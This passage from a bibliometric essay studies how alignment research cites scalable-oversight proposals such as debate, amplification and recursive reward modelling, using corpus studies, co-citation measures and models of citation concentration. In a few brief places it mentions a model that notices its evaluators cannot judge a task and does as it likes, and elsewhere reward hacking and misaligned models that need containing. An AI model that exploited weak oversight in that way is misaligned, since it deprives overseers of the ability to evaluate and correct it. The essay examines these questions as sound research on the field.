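2. They can evaluate level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level one. Judging a whole code base might be such a task, if the assistant is good at finding bugs.
3. They can evaluate level-three tasks with an assistant trained on level two, and so on.

Leike worried that under this scheme a model might recognise that a task was too hard for its current evaluators and conclude that it could do as it liked. He wanted to use the method to train AI that could do alignment research, because he thought such research was easier to evaluate than to produce. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment project, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Two months later, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) described the project as a "package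 solution" in a section that also covers amplification, recursive reward modelling and process supervision. Readers of the survey would see OpenAI's plan and the older proposals presented as parts of one programme.

In *AI Alignment*, a long survey led from Peking University, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned the list into a taxonomy. They introduce it as "some promising directions that may have not yet been implemented generally". In the February 2024 version, scalable oversight has five branches: reinforcement learning from AI or mixed feedback, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, debate, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Market making has no branch of its own. They revive the 2016 meaning of scalable oversight alongside the later one, giving two reasons why human oversight doesn't scale: frequent evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex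 to evaluate.

A taxonomy with well-known headings lets writers group later work under them, even when that work was done for other reasons. Ji and colleagues, for example, describe methods that use AI feedback as simple forms of amplification without the repetition. They also cite Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that combines the abilities of many expert systems, as evidence that amplification's training step is feasible. They concede that Gato has no safe amplification step, so it is weak evidence for the proposal as a whole.

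Google DeepMind uses a different name, amplified oversight. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make it the first step in training an aligned model, which they summarise as "improve the ability to get good oversight". The abstract lists amplified oversight alongside robust training, monitoring and access control, and doesn't name any of the 2018 proposals. But the paper assumes, as those proposals do, that human overseers alone won't be enough for sufficiently powerful systems, so AI has to help. Shah and colleagues also plan a second line of defence in case this fails, to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. Oversight is one component of their strategy, whereas Leike and colleagues had hoped in 2018 that reward modelling would solve a whole class of specification problems.

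### How later works joined

Weak-to-strong generalization was at first treated separately from the other proposals. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the idea in December 2023, after the first version of the survey by Ji and colleagues had appeared. The survey later gave it a separate section, directly after scalable oversight. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls amplification and recursive reward modelling "earlier discussions" of scalable oversight and treats learning from unreliable labels as a related problem. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) discusses the 2016 paper and the three 2018 proposals in one paragraph and weak-to-strong generalization in another. By October 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Dung and Mai, had placed it under scalable oversight, between debate and amplification. Overman and Bayati did much the same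 in 2026.

Other works joined the set because they build on debate. Authors cite a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues for its tests of debate with weak AI judges, and they cite Brown-Cohen and colleagues for protocols that make debate more efficient or protect it against obscure arguments. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), a version of a paper by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, lists doubly-efficient debate as a proposed improvement. An author who cites works like these usually still needs the 2018 debate paper to explain what they test or improve.

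The 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, on how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows, joined the set as a complement to the individual methods rather than an alternative to them. Overman and Bayati review those methods first, then introduce the study as work "from a meta perspective".

If newer proposals replaced older ones, papers from 2025 and 2026 should mention fewer of the 2018 proposals. The table below compares six papers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the only one not yet introduced, is about combining human and AI judgement and uses DeepMind's term "amplified oversight".

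| Paper | 2018 proposals | Newer work listed with them |
|---|---|---|
| *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, March 2025 | All three | Weak-to-strong generalization, in a separate paragraph |
| *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, April 2025 | All three | Market making, self-critique, doubly-efficient debate |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Debate and recursive reward modelling; the amplification paper only for general points | Prover-verifier games, self-critique, market making, weak-to-strong generalization, Engels and colleagues |
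| Dung and Mai, October 2025 | Debate and amplification | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| *Human-AI Complementarity*, October 2025 | All three, in an appendix | Market making, experiments on debate |
| Overman and Bayati, May 2026 | All three | Weak-to-strong generalization, Kenton and colleagues, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Engels and colleagues, AI control |

In these six papers, researchers mostly add new proposals to the existing list. All six include debate, and four present all three proposals. Kenton and colleagues' one-sentence list from 2026 also includes all three, plus weak-to-strong generalization. However, the sample is small and leans towards papers that use the term "scalable oversight" or DeepMind's equivalent. Researchers who use those terms are probably the most likely to know and cite the older work.

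Newer entries sometimes disappear from the list too. Market making and self-critique are more recent than debate, but the 2026 review by Overman and Bayati includes neither.

Dung and Mai come closest to replacing one proposal with another, since they include weak-to-strong generalization and omit recursive reward modelling. They chose seven techniques to represent four influential categories, so they had a reason to be selective. Their list also includes RLHF, its AI-feedback version, representation engineering (changing a model's behaviour through its internal activity) and Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals).

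Dung and Mai include both debate and amplification, but they also give a reason to expect that more proposals would have been replaced by now. Debate and amplification assume that a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Developers now train models for ability first and align them afterwards, which makes the two proposals harder to combine with current training.

Researchers can keep citing an older proposal because it is useful for comparison, even when they don't plan to use it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having evaluators judge critiques of critiques. It groups earlier protocols under debate and task decomposition, and distinguishes its method from debate on the grounds that its judge can reject both sides. In their 2025 paper on the oversight game, Overman and Bayati write that existing work addresses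 how to oversee an AI, while theirs addresses when. Readers need to know the older proposals to follow either comparison.

Recursive reward modelling and amplification have also become standard categories outside related-work sections. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, defines each as a separate research area. Descriptions of them vary more than the names do. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* describes recursive reward modelling as removing people from the loop after the first round, whereas in the 2018 proposal the user gives feedback in every round, with more help each time.

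### One shared problem or a few authors

One explanation is that the proposals are cited together because they are similar. Each is a way to train a model on tasks that the trainer can't judge unaided, and each uses AI to help with the judging. The 2018 comparisons support this explanation because they show which parts of the methods correspond and how to turn one method into another. Bowman and colleagues also included market making, although its author was at a different institute, because it addresses the same problem by similar means.

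The other explanation is that a few people and laboratories defined the problem that their own proposals answer. The evidence for overlap is strong. The core papers share authors, and Irving and colleagues thank Leike for comments, while Leike and colleagues thank Christiano, Irving and Amodei. Three people who co-wrote core papers, Amodei, Olah and Tom Brown, also co-wrote the 2022 Anthropic paper. The DeepMind paper's authors include Shane Legg and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote core papers, and Kenton and Brown-Cohen, whose later work joined the list. Irving co-wrote the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate.

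Overlap alone proves little, since people who work on a problem tend to know each other and are often the best qualified to describe it. The change in the definition of scalable oversight is better evidence. *Concrete Problems* named the problem and suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning as an approach. The name stayed in use, but none of the lists here includes that suggestion. Once scalable oversight meant supervising models that might exceed human ability, the 2018 proposals became the obvious answers instead of the 2016 one. The change was reasonable because models had improved and the harder problem had become more urgent. But it was still a choice, and people who had written core papers took part in it.

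Different definitions produce different lists. Hubinger required an answer to inner alignment, so each 2018 proposal needed an additional check. Ji and colleagues counted the cost of human feedback as part of the problem and included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Dung and Mai wanted examples that might fail in different ways and left out recursive reward modelling. All three lists include debate and amplification.

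That agreement would be stronger evidence of a natural grouping if the authors had reached it independently. Dung and Mai choose most of their techniques from a category they take from the survey by Ji and colleagues, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* refers readers to Bowman and colleagues for a review that it calls slightly dated. Later lists are therefore weaker evidence than the technical comparisons of 2018. Those comparisons came from the proposals' own authors, but anyone can check the argument that perfect debate and perfect amplification reach the same class of problems. That argument is a good reason to discuss the two together, though it doesn't show which other approaches belong with them.

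## Measuring the canon, and what the measurements show

If alignment researchers cite the five core papers by default and as a group, many new papers should cite at least one of them, and those that cite one should often cite others. Researchers have mapped AI safety research several times since 2020, but mostly to study its growth, topics or collaborations. The ranking of the most cited works depends heavily on which papers the count includes, and in some counts none of the core papers is near the top.

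### How the corpus changes the list

Every citation study needs a *corpus*, the set of papers it counts, and rules for what goes into it. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started from one of the broadest. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET had merged six databases of scholarly literature and sorted the papers into clusters according to their citation links. Nearly 2,000 clusters, with more than 1.9 million papers, were mostly about AI. Toner and Acharya looked for safety research among them in four steps:

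1. They drew up keywords for robustness (keeping AI systems from failing in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding how models work) and reward learning (having a system learn its objective, usually from people).
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters.
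4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Three covered reward learning, the subject of the 2017 paper on human preferences. The most-cited work in those three was a 2009 survey by Brenna Argall and colleagues of robots that learn from demonstrations, followed by two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004 and by Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Much of the research in these clusters aimed to make robots respond better to their users, and Toner and Acharya call reward learning an awkward fit with the idea of AI safety.

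*Concrete Problems* was in a different cluster, which did not meet their search criteria but which they describe in an appendix. Its 1,268 papers mixed philosophy, futurism and some technical safety work. The most-cited publication by far was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Concrete Problems* came second, ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Many reviews of scalable oversight begin by citing *Concrete Problems*, but its citation links placed it closer to books about the future of AI than to research on learning from people.

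Toner and Acharya single out none of the 2018 proposals, but this is weak evidence that few people cited them. The keywords for reward learning included "scalable supervision", the phrase from the abstract of *Concrete Problems*, but not "scalable oversight", "debate" or "amplification". They also warn that reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning might sit in a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which they would not have counted as safety. That could explain why the human preferences paper is missing from their top three. Relevance was also difficult to judge. They estimate the share of relevant papers in one reward-learning cluster at 81% in the main text but 56% in an appendix.

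CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later used a wider definition, counting research whose main subject is directly related to making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. By that standard, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. The prominent clusters include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Ranking this corpus by citations would probably put papers on fairness and explanation well above those on debate.

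A narrower approach is to collect the publications of organisations known for safety work. This can leave out important papers by people who work elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, for example, was first author of two 2019 papers on making image classifiers more robust. *AugMix*, a training method, had co-authors at DeepMind. The other paper, a benchmark of common image corruptions such as blur and noise, had no DeepMind co-authors but had about four times as many citations around the end of 2020. A compiler who starts from DeepMind's publications will include *AugMix* but may miss the benchmark, which could otherwise have led the list of safety papers for 2019.

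The compiler could instead select papers by motive, including one only if its authors probably would not have written it without concerns about very capable AI. Both robustness papers might then drop out, and the core papers would rise. But authors rarely state their motives in technical papers, and a compiler who has to guess them may judge by where the authors work.

Researchers could also build a corpus from reading lists and course syllabuses. These are a good record of what practitioners consider important, but finding the core papers in such a corpus proves little, because the people who wrote the lists had already chosen the canon. Smart and colleagues' sample has a related limitation. They searched for papers on value alignment that cited their four canonical works, found 576, ranked these by citations on Google Scholar and kept 94 for close reading. This sample can't show how many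 papers on value alignment don't cite those works, because a paper had to cite them to be included.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, grouped papers by their text instead of their citations. They analysed 707 preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication) and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then sorted similar texts into five groups, which the researchers labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

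Scalable oversight is not one of the five groups. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote four of the core papers, is among the most prolific authors in both tool alignment and value alignment, so the research around the canon may span both groups. It might also have formed its own group if the researchers had asked for more than five. They say their choice of number was partly subjective, and that similar texts need not share a method. Their corpus also points to a gap in citation studies, since it contains three times as many forum posts as preprints and most citation databases don't track links between posts.

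The most recent corpus is much larger. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, all from 2020 to 2025. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of ordinary models in a different class. That left 2,182 safety papers, each with one main subject:

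| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| All other subjects | 488 | 22.4% |

Only about one safety paper in twenty was mainly about scalable oversight. The true share of research on it may be higher, because papers on alignment training can also cover oversight and the corpus leaves out preprints that never appeared at these conferences. The language model that labeled the papers also made mistakes. A second model checked samples of its labels, and where the two disagreed, a human reviewer sided with the original label in 73% of 131 cases. Even allowing generously for such errors, the works that scalable oversight researchers cite by default can't represent what AI safety researchers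 as a whole read.

### Growth and citation totals

Every study of the field's growth found a rapid increase, but the studies measured different things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which is included in the table, uses generative AI papers from academic and corporate institutions. The table's last row comes from a keyword search of preprints that counts each paper once, even if several keywords match.

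| Source | What it counts | Size or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters | Perhaps less than 1% of AI research |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment preprints and forum posts | From under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022 |
| ETO | AI safety, broadly defined | Up 315% from 2017 to 2022; about 2% of AI research |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Safety and reliability papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%); 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20%) |
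| Silva | AI safety, narrowly defined, at ten conferences | From 34 papers in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) |
| Keyword search | Preprints with safety phrases in the title or abstract | From 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025 |

Estimates of safety's share of research range from under 1% to 20%, depending on how safety is defined and what it is compared with. Estimates of when its growth began vary less. *AI safety* (2020), an early bibliometric study, found a marked rise from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* found growth from 2016, the year of *Concrete Problems*. *Concrete Problems* did not necessarily cause the growth, since deep learning was spreading quickly in the same years.

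Some apparent trends come from the way researchers collect papers. Kirchner and colleagues saw the number of alignment preprints fall sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on preprints from the main AI category. With the extra papers included, preprints grew as fast as forum posts. Keyword searches can instead collect too many papers. Searching for "interpretability" alone returns many ordinary machine learning papers, and more specific phrases cut the number of results severalfold.

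Growth on this scale makes citation totals misleading. Suppose 10% of the 2021 preprints in the last row of the table, about 35, cited the debate paper. If only 2% of the 2025 preprints did, the paper would still gain about 76 citations that year, more than twice as many, even though researchers had become less likely to cite it. We need the share of new papers that cite a work to tell whether it is still a default reference.

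Even the share would be hard to interpret for the human preferences paper. A search of preprints for RLHF and closely related methods finds 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, and by then RLHF had become a standard way to train language models. Many people who cite the 2017 paper now are probably citing it as the source of a routine technique, and have no particular interest in supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge.

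### Why databases disagree about the core papers

The simplest measurement would be a citation count for each of the five papers, taken from one database on the same day. None of the corpus studies named here includes these counts. Rough Google Scholar figures are available for two of the papers: about 5,000 citing works for *Concrete Problems* in 2026, and more than 1,000 for the human preferences paper, according to Smart and colleagues. The second figure is only a minimum, so we can't tell from these which paper has more citations.

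Citation counts from different databases shouldn't go into one ranking, because databases treat preprints differently and most of the core papers are preprints. Google's research site lists the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues as a preprint on arXiv, the repository where most AI researchers post their work. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the debate and amplification papers only under arXiv. An astronomy and physics database classifies the paper by Leike and colleagues as an arXiv e-print. The human preferences paper is the exception, since it also appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

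A database that covers only journals and conference proceedings can miss the other four papers, or include them only in other papers' reference lists. It will also miss citations from preprints, which matter a great deal because the field publishes so much of its work that way. Databases that cover preprints have to match different versions of a paper. If one treats the preprint and the conference version of the human preferences paper as separate works, it splits the citations between them.

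Revisions to the citing papers cause the same problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released their benchmark under two titles, one ending in "Mechanisms" and the other in "Protocols". A database that treats these as two papers will count two citations of the debate paper from one piece of research. The references in *The Oversight Game* changed between versions, so the citations counted depend on which version the database indexed.

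Counting rules can make an even larger difference. Rankless' *Jan Leike*, a profile built from the open database OpenAlex, lists 70 papers and about 7,200 citations for Leike on one line, then 12 papers and 35 citations on the next. The lower citation figure includes only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited. Neither figure is a reliable measure of his influence or a count of how many people cite the paper on reward modelling. Rankless also warns that OpenAlex has incomplete records, mixes up some authors and takes time to add new data.

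### A count of 16 recent papers

A small count can at least show which core papers are cited together and what they are cited for. The count below covers 16 papers from 2025 and 2026, ten about scalable oversight and six about other questions in alignment and AI safety.

The count covers references to the core papers in passages where a citing paper discusses oversight methods, alignment problems or its own approach. A reference counts even if the citing paper describes the proposal only briefly. The numbers are minimums, since a paper may cite other core papers outside these passages. Two versions of the same paper count once, and the version used for *The Oversight Game* is from October 2025.

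These are the ten papers on scalable oversight:

| Paper | Core papers | Place and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Overman and Bayati, 2026 | Concrete problems, debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | Background in a literature review; the 2016 paper also for early work on side effects |
| Overman and Bayati, 2025 | Human preferences, debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | Background and contrast; recursive reward modelling only in the introduction |
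| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | Human preferences, debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | Debate as the best-known protocol; amplification and reward modelling in a list of alternatives |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | Source of the debate format; background |
| *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, 2025 | Concrete problems, debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | One paragraph on earlier work |
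| *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025 | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | Background in an appendix |
| *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, 2025 | Debate | Contrast with its own method |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Concrete problems, debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling | Debate as the training method; the 2016 paper for reward hacking; the others in one sentence |
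| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026 | Debate, amplification | About a sentence of background each |
| *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026 | Concrete problems, debate | Debate as the subject; the 2016 paper as one of eleven references for a single claim |

The comparison group is more mixed. It includes a philosophical analysis, a survey of experts, and studies of the research literature itself:

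| Paper | Core papers | Place and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dung and Mai, 2025 | Debate, amplification | Two of the seven techniques whose possible failures they compare |
| *Expert Survey*, 2025 | Amplification, recursive reward modelling | Separate research areas in a survey of priorities |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025 | Concrete problems | In the reference list; purpose not classified |
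| *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026 | Debate, recursive reward modelling | A line or two each in a review of methods |
| Smart and colleagues, 2026 | Human preferences, recursive reward modelling | A starting point for their sample; a quoted example of a paper that leaves open whose values AI should follow |
| Silva, 2026 | None | The main text takes its definition of safety from newer sources |

The totals differ sharply between the groups:

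| Core paper | Scalable oversight (of 10) | Comparison group (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete problems | 4 | 1 |
| Human preferences | 2 | 1 |
| Debate | 10 | 2 |
| Amplification | 8 | 2 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 7 | 3 |

All ten papers on scalable oversight cite debate, and seven cite all three proposals from 2018. None of the comparison papers cites all three. The two older core papers appear less often. The figure for human preferences is probably the least accurate, because authors often cite that paper for RLHF elsewhere in the text. If the count had used the later version of *The Oversight Game*, the scalable oversight papers would have five citations of *Concrete Problems* and one of human preferences.

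Debate is also the core proposal that authors most clearly use. Two of the ten papers in the first group train models with it or develop its theory, while amplification and recursive reward modelling mostly appear as background or in lists of alternatives. Dung and Mai, in the comparison group, examine amplification more closely than most of the papers on scalable oversight do. Being outside the subfield may help them, because they need to know how the technique could fail, whereas an author with a new oversight method may only need to show how the new method differs.

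Choosing papers by topic inflates these results. A paper on scalable oversight almost has to mention earlier proposals for scalable oversight, and two of the ten have debate in their titles. Another two are both by Overman and Bayati. The comparison group probably has a milder form of the same bias. Its papers discuss alignment or safety broadly, and none is a technical paper on interpretability or red-teaming, which together make up more than half of the safety papers in Silva's corpus.

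Silva's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If papers on scalable oversight are 5% of safety research, and the other 95% behaved like the comparison group, about 37% of safety papers would refer to debate:

0.05 × 10/10 + 0.95 × 2/6 ≈ 0.37

By the same calculation, the share that refers to all three 2018 proposals would fall from 70% to about 4%. Six hand-picked papers can't support an estimate for a whole field, and the figure for debate is probably much too high. But the calculation shows how a nearly universal habit in one subfield can be uncommon in the wider field.

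### How often the core papers appear together

*Co-citation* is the appearance of two works together in one later paper's reference list. A simple measure of its strength is the number of papers that cite both works, divided by the number that cite either:

S(A, B) = n(A and B) / (n(A) + n(B) − n(A and B))

The subtraction keeps papers that cite both works from counting twice. S is 1 if every paper that cites one work also cites the other, and 0 if no paper cites both. In the scalable oversight group, ten papers refer to debate, eight to amplification, and eight to both, so the strength is

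S = 8 / (10 + 8 − 8) = 0.80

The citation overlap between amplification and recursive reward modelling is 7 / (8 + 7 − 7), or about 0.88. Between debate and *Concrete Problems*, it is only 0.40. The three proposals from 2018 are therefore cited together much more consistently than the five core papers are, at least in these ten papers.

Adding the six papers in the comparison group, for a total of 16, weakens even the strongest pairs. The figure for debate and amplification drops from 0.80 to 0.69, and the figure for amplification and recursive reward modelling drops from 0.88 to 0.67. Because this reverses the order of the two pairs, small differences between pairs are not meaningful here.

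S also understates the overlap between two works when one is cited far more than the other. Suppose that 5,000 papers cite one work, 1,000 cite another, and all 1,000 cite both. S is then only 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.20, even though every paper that cites the second work also cites the first. This would matter for the human preferences paper, because so many papers on language models cite it for RLHF. A better figure in that case is the share of papers citing the debate paper that also cite the human preferences paper, which excludes the RLHF papers that don't cite the debate paper.

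With a large enough corpus, researchers can map co-citations. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) does this for studies of whether people trust AI systems. Each point on its map is a cited work, and a thicker line between two points means more papers cite both. Eight of the ten most influential works fall into a single cluster. Three older works on trust, from 1995, 2004 and 2015, sit at the centre and connect the clusters.

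A similar map for alignment could test whether the five core papers form one canon or several. Toner and Acharya's results suggest that *Concrete Problems* might belong with general works on AI risk. The human preferences paper could be grouped with papers on training language models, leaving debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as a small, closely linked group. That would fit the count of 16 papers.

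A reliable estimate of how often alignment papers cite the core works would also need a random sample. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a suitable design, though it was designed to check how well alignment papers follow good research practice. The registered plan is to randomly sample at least 30 papers from four areas: RLHF, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. Two people would code each paper, and the study would report how often they agree.

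A study of the canon that used this design would have to add scalable oversight as a fifth area, then weight each area by its share of the field. It would also need more papers. If half the papers in a simple random sample of 30 cited a core work, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. With 400 papers, it would be about 5.

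## Why citations gather on a few papers

In most fields, a few papers get a large share of the citations and most get very few. The most cited papers may be the best ones, but several other processes would produce the same pattern even if every paper were equally good. Some of these processes fit alignment better than others.

### Cumulative advantage

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, named after a parable in the Gospel of Matthew. When two scientists independently make the same discovery, the more famous one tends to get the credit, and so becomes more famous still. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a similar process for papers, which he called *cumulative advantage*, in which being cited leads to further citations.

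A model with two colours of ball gives an idea of how far this can go. An urn holds one black ball and one white ball, which stand for one citation each to two equally good papers. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The first draw gives one paper a 2 to 1 lead. That paper then has a two-thirds chance of getting the next citation too, so the chance of a 3 to 1 split in favour of black is

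1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The chance of 3 to 1 in favour of white is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for a tie. All possible splits remain equally likely however long the drawing continues. When the two papers have 100 citations between them, a 99 to 1 split is as likely as 50 to 50. Each paper's share settles in the long run, but it can settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. Half the time, one paper ends with more than three quarters of the citations.

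An early lead is hard to reverse. Suppose one paper starts with b citations and the other with a smaller number, w. Wallstrom (2011) showed in *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* that the trailing paper's chance of finishing ahead equals the chance of getting fewer than w heads in b + w − 1 tosses of a fair coin. From a 5 to 1 start, that means no heads in five tosses, or 1 chance in 32. The trailing paper has twice that chance, 1 in 16, of ever drawing level, because after a tie either paper is equally likely to finish ahead. A start of 10 to 2 has the same ratio, but the trailing paper's chance of finishing ahead drops to about 1 in 171.

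New papers also keep appearing, and they start with no citations. *The dominating colour of an infinite Pólya urn model* (2015) analyses an urn that new colours keep entering, each with a single ball. The chance that a new colour ever catches up with an established one falls at least exponentially as the established colour's number of balls grows, and only a finite number of colours ever take the lead.

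Price's model covers a whole literature. Each new paper cites m earlier papers on average. An earlier paper's chance of getting one of these citations is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations it already has and r is a positive constant that gives uncited papers a chance. Among papers with many citations, the fraction pₖ with exactly k citations then follows the rule

pₖ ∝ k^(−α), where α = 2 + r/m

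This rule produces the long tail that Price found in citation data in 1965, where many papers have few citations and a few have very many. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) fitted the model to 2,407 physics papers about networks and got an α of 2.28. At that value, papers with 200 citations are about a fifth as common as papers with 100.

Newman also worked out how many citations a paper should expect given its place in the order of publication. If t runs from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest, the average is

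r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

With the fitted r of 6.38, a paper one hundredth of the way through the sequence should have about 227 citations, and a paper halfway through should have fewer than five. The real figures were similarly lopsided. The first 10% of the papers averaged 101 citations, the next 10% averaged 26, and the most recent 10% averaged 0.08. Newman collected the data from five early papers and the papers that cited them, which inflates the first average somewhat.

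*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) examines the 1999 paper that founded the study of scale-free networks. That founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers on the subject would suggest, close to the model's prediction of 9.46. The model requires a field that began cleanly with one paper, which alignment did not.

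Newman's results suggest that the first-mover effect also depends on a topic having its own literature. He found a strong effect over 24 years of research on "strange matter", a topic in particle physics, but none for adult neural stem cells, apparently because those papers belong to a larger literature on neural stem cells in general. If so, the effect should be clearer for debate and amplification, which have a small literature largely to themselves, than for the human preferences paper, which now belongs to the huge literature on training language models.

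Cumulative advantage alone doesn't explain the citations in the ten recent papers on scalable oversight counted earlier. It would give older papers more citations, as *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) points out, but the three 2018 proposals appear in those ten papers far more often than the two older core papers do. A head start can explain why debate has stayed ahead of later rivals such as market making, but not how it overtook *Concrete Problems*. When the meaning of scalable oversight changed, the 2018 proposals may have gained a head start of their own by being the earliest answers to the new version of the problem.

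### Papers as shorthand

A citation can also take the place of an explanation. In 1978 Henry Small, who studied citation indexes, examined how chemists wrote about the papers they cited most often. He found that they mostly cited a given paper for the same idea, and he called such papers concept symbols. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) uses an older phrase, "intellectual badges", for well-known papers that authors cite to help readers place new work.

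Most citations are little more than shorthand that saves space. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify citations in 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. The model labelled 60% of them as mentions, which give background or acknowledge a work without clearly supporting or disputing anything. Another 21% supported the citing paper's claims or approach, and 19% marked a contrast. Alignment researchers who cite the core papers mainly as background are therefore citing the way language processing researchers usually do.

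If the core papers are concept symbols, authors who cite them should agree on what each one stands for. They largely agree about debate and about amplification, which most summaries reduce to splitting hard tasks into easier ones. They agree less about recursive reward modelling, which they summarise in conflicting ways. *Concrete Problems* stands for several ideas, including reward hacking, side effects and scalable oversight. This makes it useful in many kinds of paper, which may be one reason it has roughly 5,000 citations.

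Using citations as shorthand also helps explain why papers continue to be cited as they age. In the conference papers that Liu and colleagues studied, work cited as background was about three years old on average. The 2018 proposals were seven or eight years old when the papers in the earlier count cited them. A method can go out of date in that time, but its name can still be the quickest way to tell a reader what a new method resembles. The need for shorthand doesn't determine which paper gets used, however, since any clear early paper on AI debaters could have filled the role.

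### Copied references

Authors can also take references from other papers' lists. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) uses misprints to estimate how common this is. One well-known physics paper had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained an error in the volume, page or year. Only 45 of these errors were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two authors would rarely make the same error by chance, so most of those who repeated one must have copied it.

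The estimate works as follows. Let T be the total number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. Each distinct misprint needs one person to introduce it, and the other T − D citations repeat somebody's error. The share of citations that come from the original paper is then roughly

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

Correcting for errors that people introduce while copying changes this figure only to 0.22. Across twelve physics papers, the corrected figure ranged from 11% to 58%, and Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy about 70 to 90% of citations. In an earlier paper, *Read before you cite!*, they made the point more provocatively, estimating that only about 20% of citers read the original.

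That wording goes further than the data, because someone can read a paper carefully and still copy its page numbers from another bibliography. The later paper concedes that copying can't prove an author didn't read the work, though it treats not having read it as the natural assumption. Estimates of the copying rate also vary. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, from the same series, discusses two earlier studies of repeated misquotations, which suggest rates of 86% and 23%. The 86% figure comes from only seven papers.

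Copying can explain cumulative advantage. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, a scientist picks a few recent papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. Nobody in the model prefers famous papers, but if 80 of 100 recent papers cite debate and eight cite market making, a scientist who opens one at random is ten times as likely to find the debate reference. In simulations, the model closely matched the real distribution of citations. It also reproduced the gradual fall in citations to ageing papers and the occasional paper that gets little notice for years before its citations rise sharply.

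Copying also predicts that certain references will appear together, because an author who borrows a sentence listing debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling borrows all three references. The urn and Price's model predict only which papers will have many citations, not which will be cited together. Most of the scalable oversight papers counted earlier do cite all three. This is only suggestive, since similar proposals would also appear together if every author had read and compared them. Repeated misprints would be better evidence of copying, but modern authors often download references ready-made, so a researcher would have to check that the error didn't come from a database.

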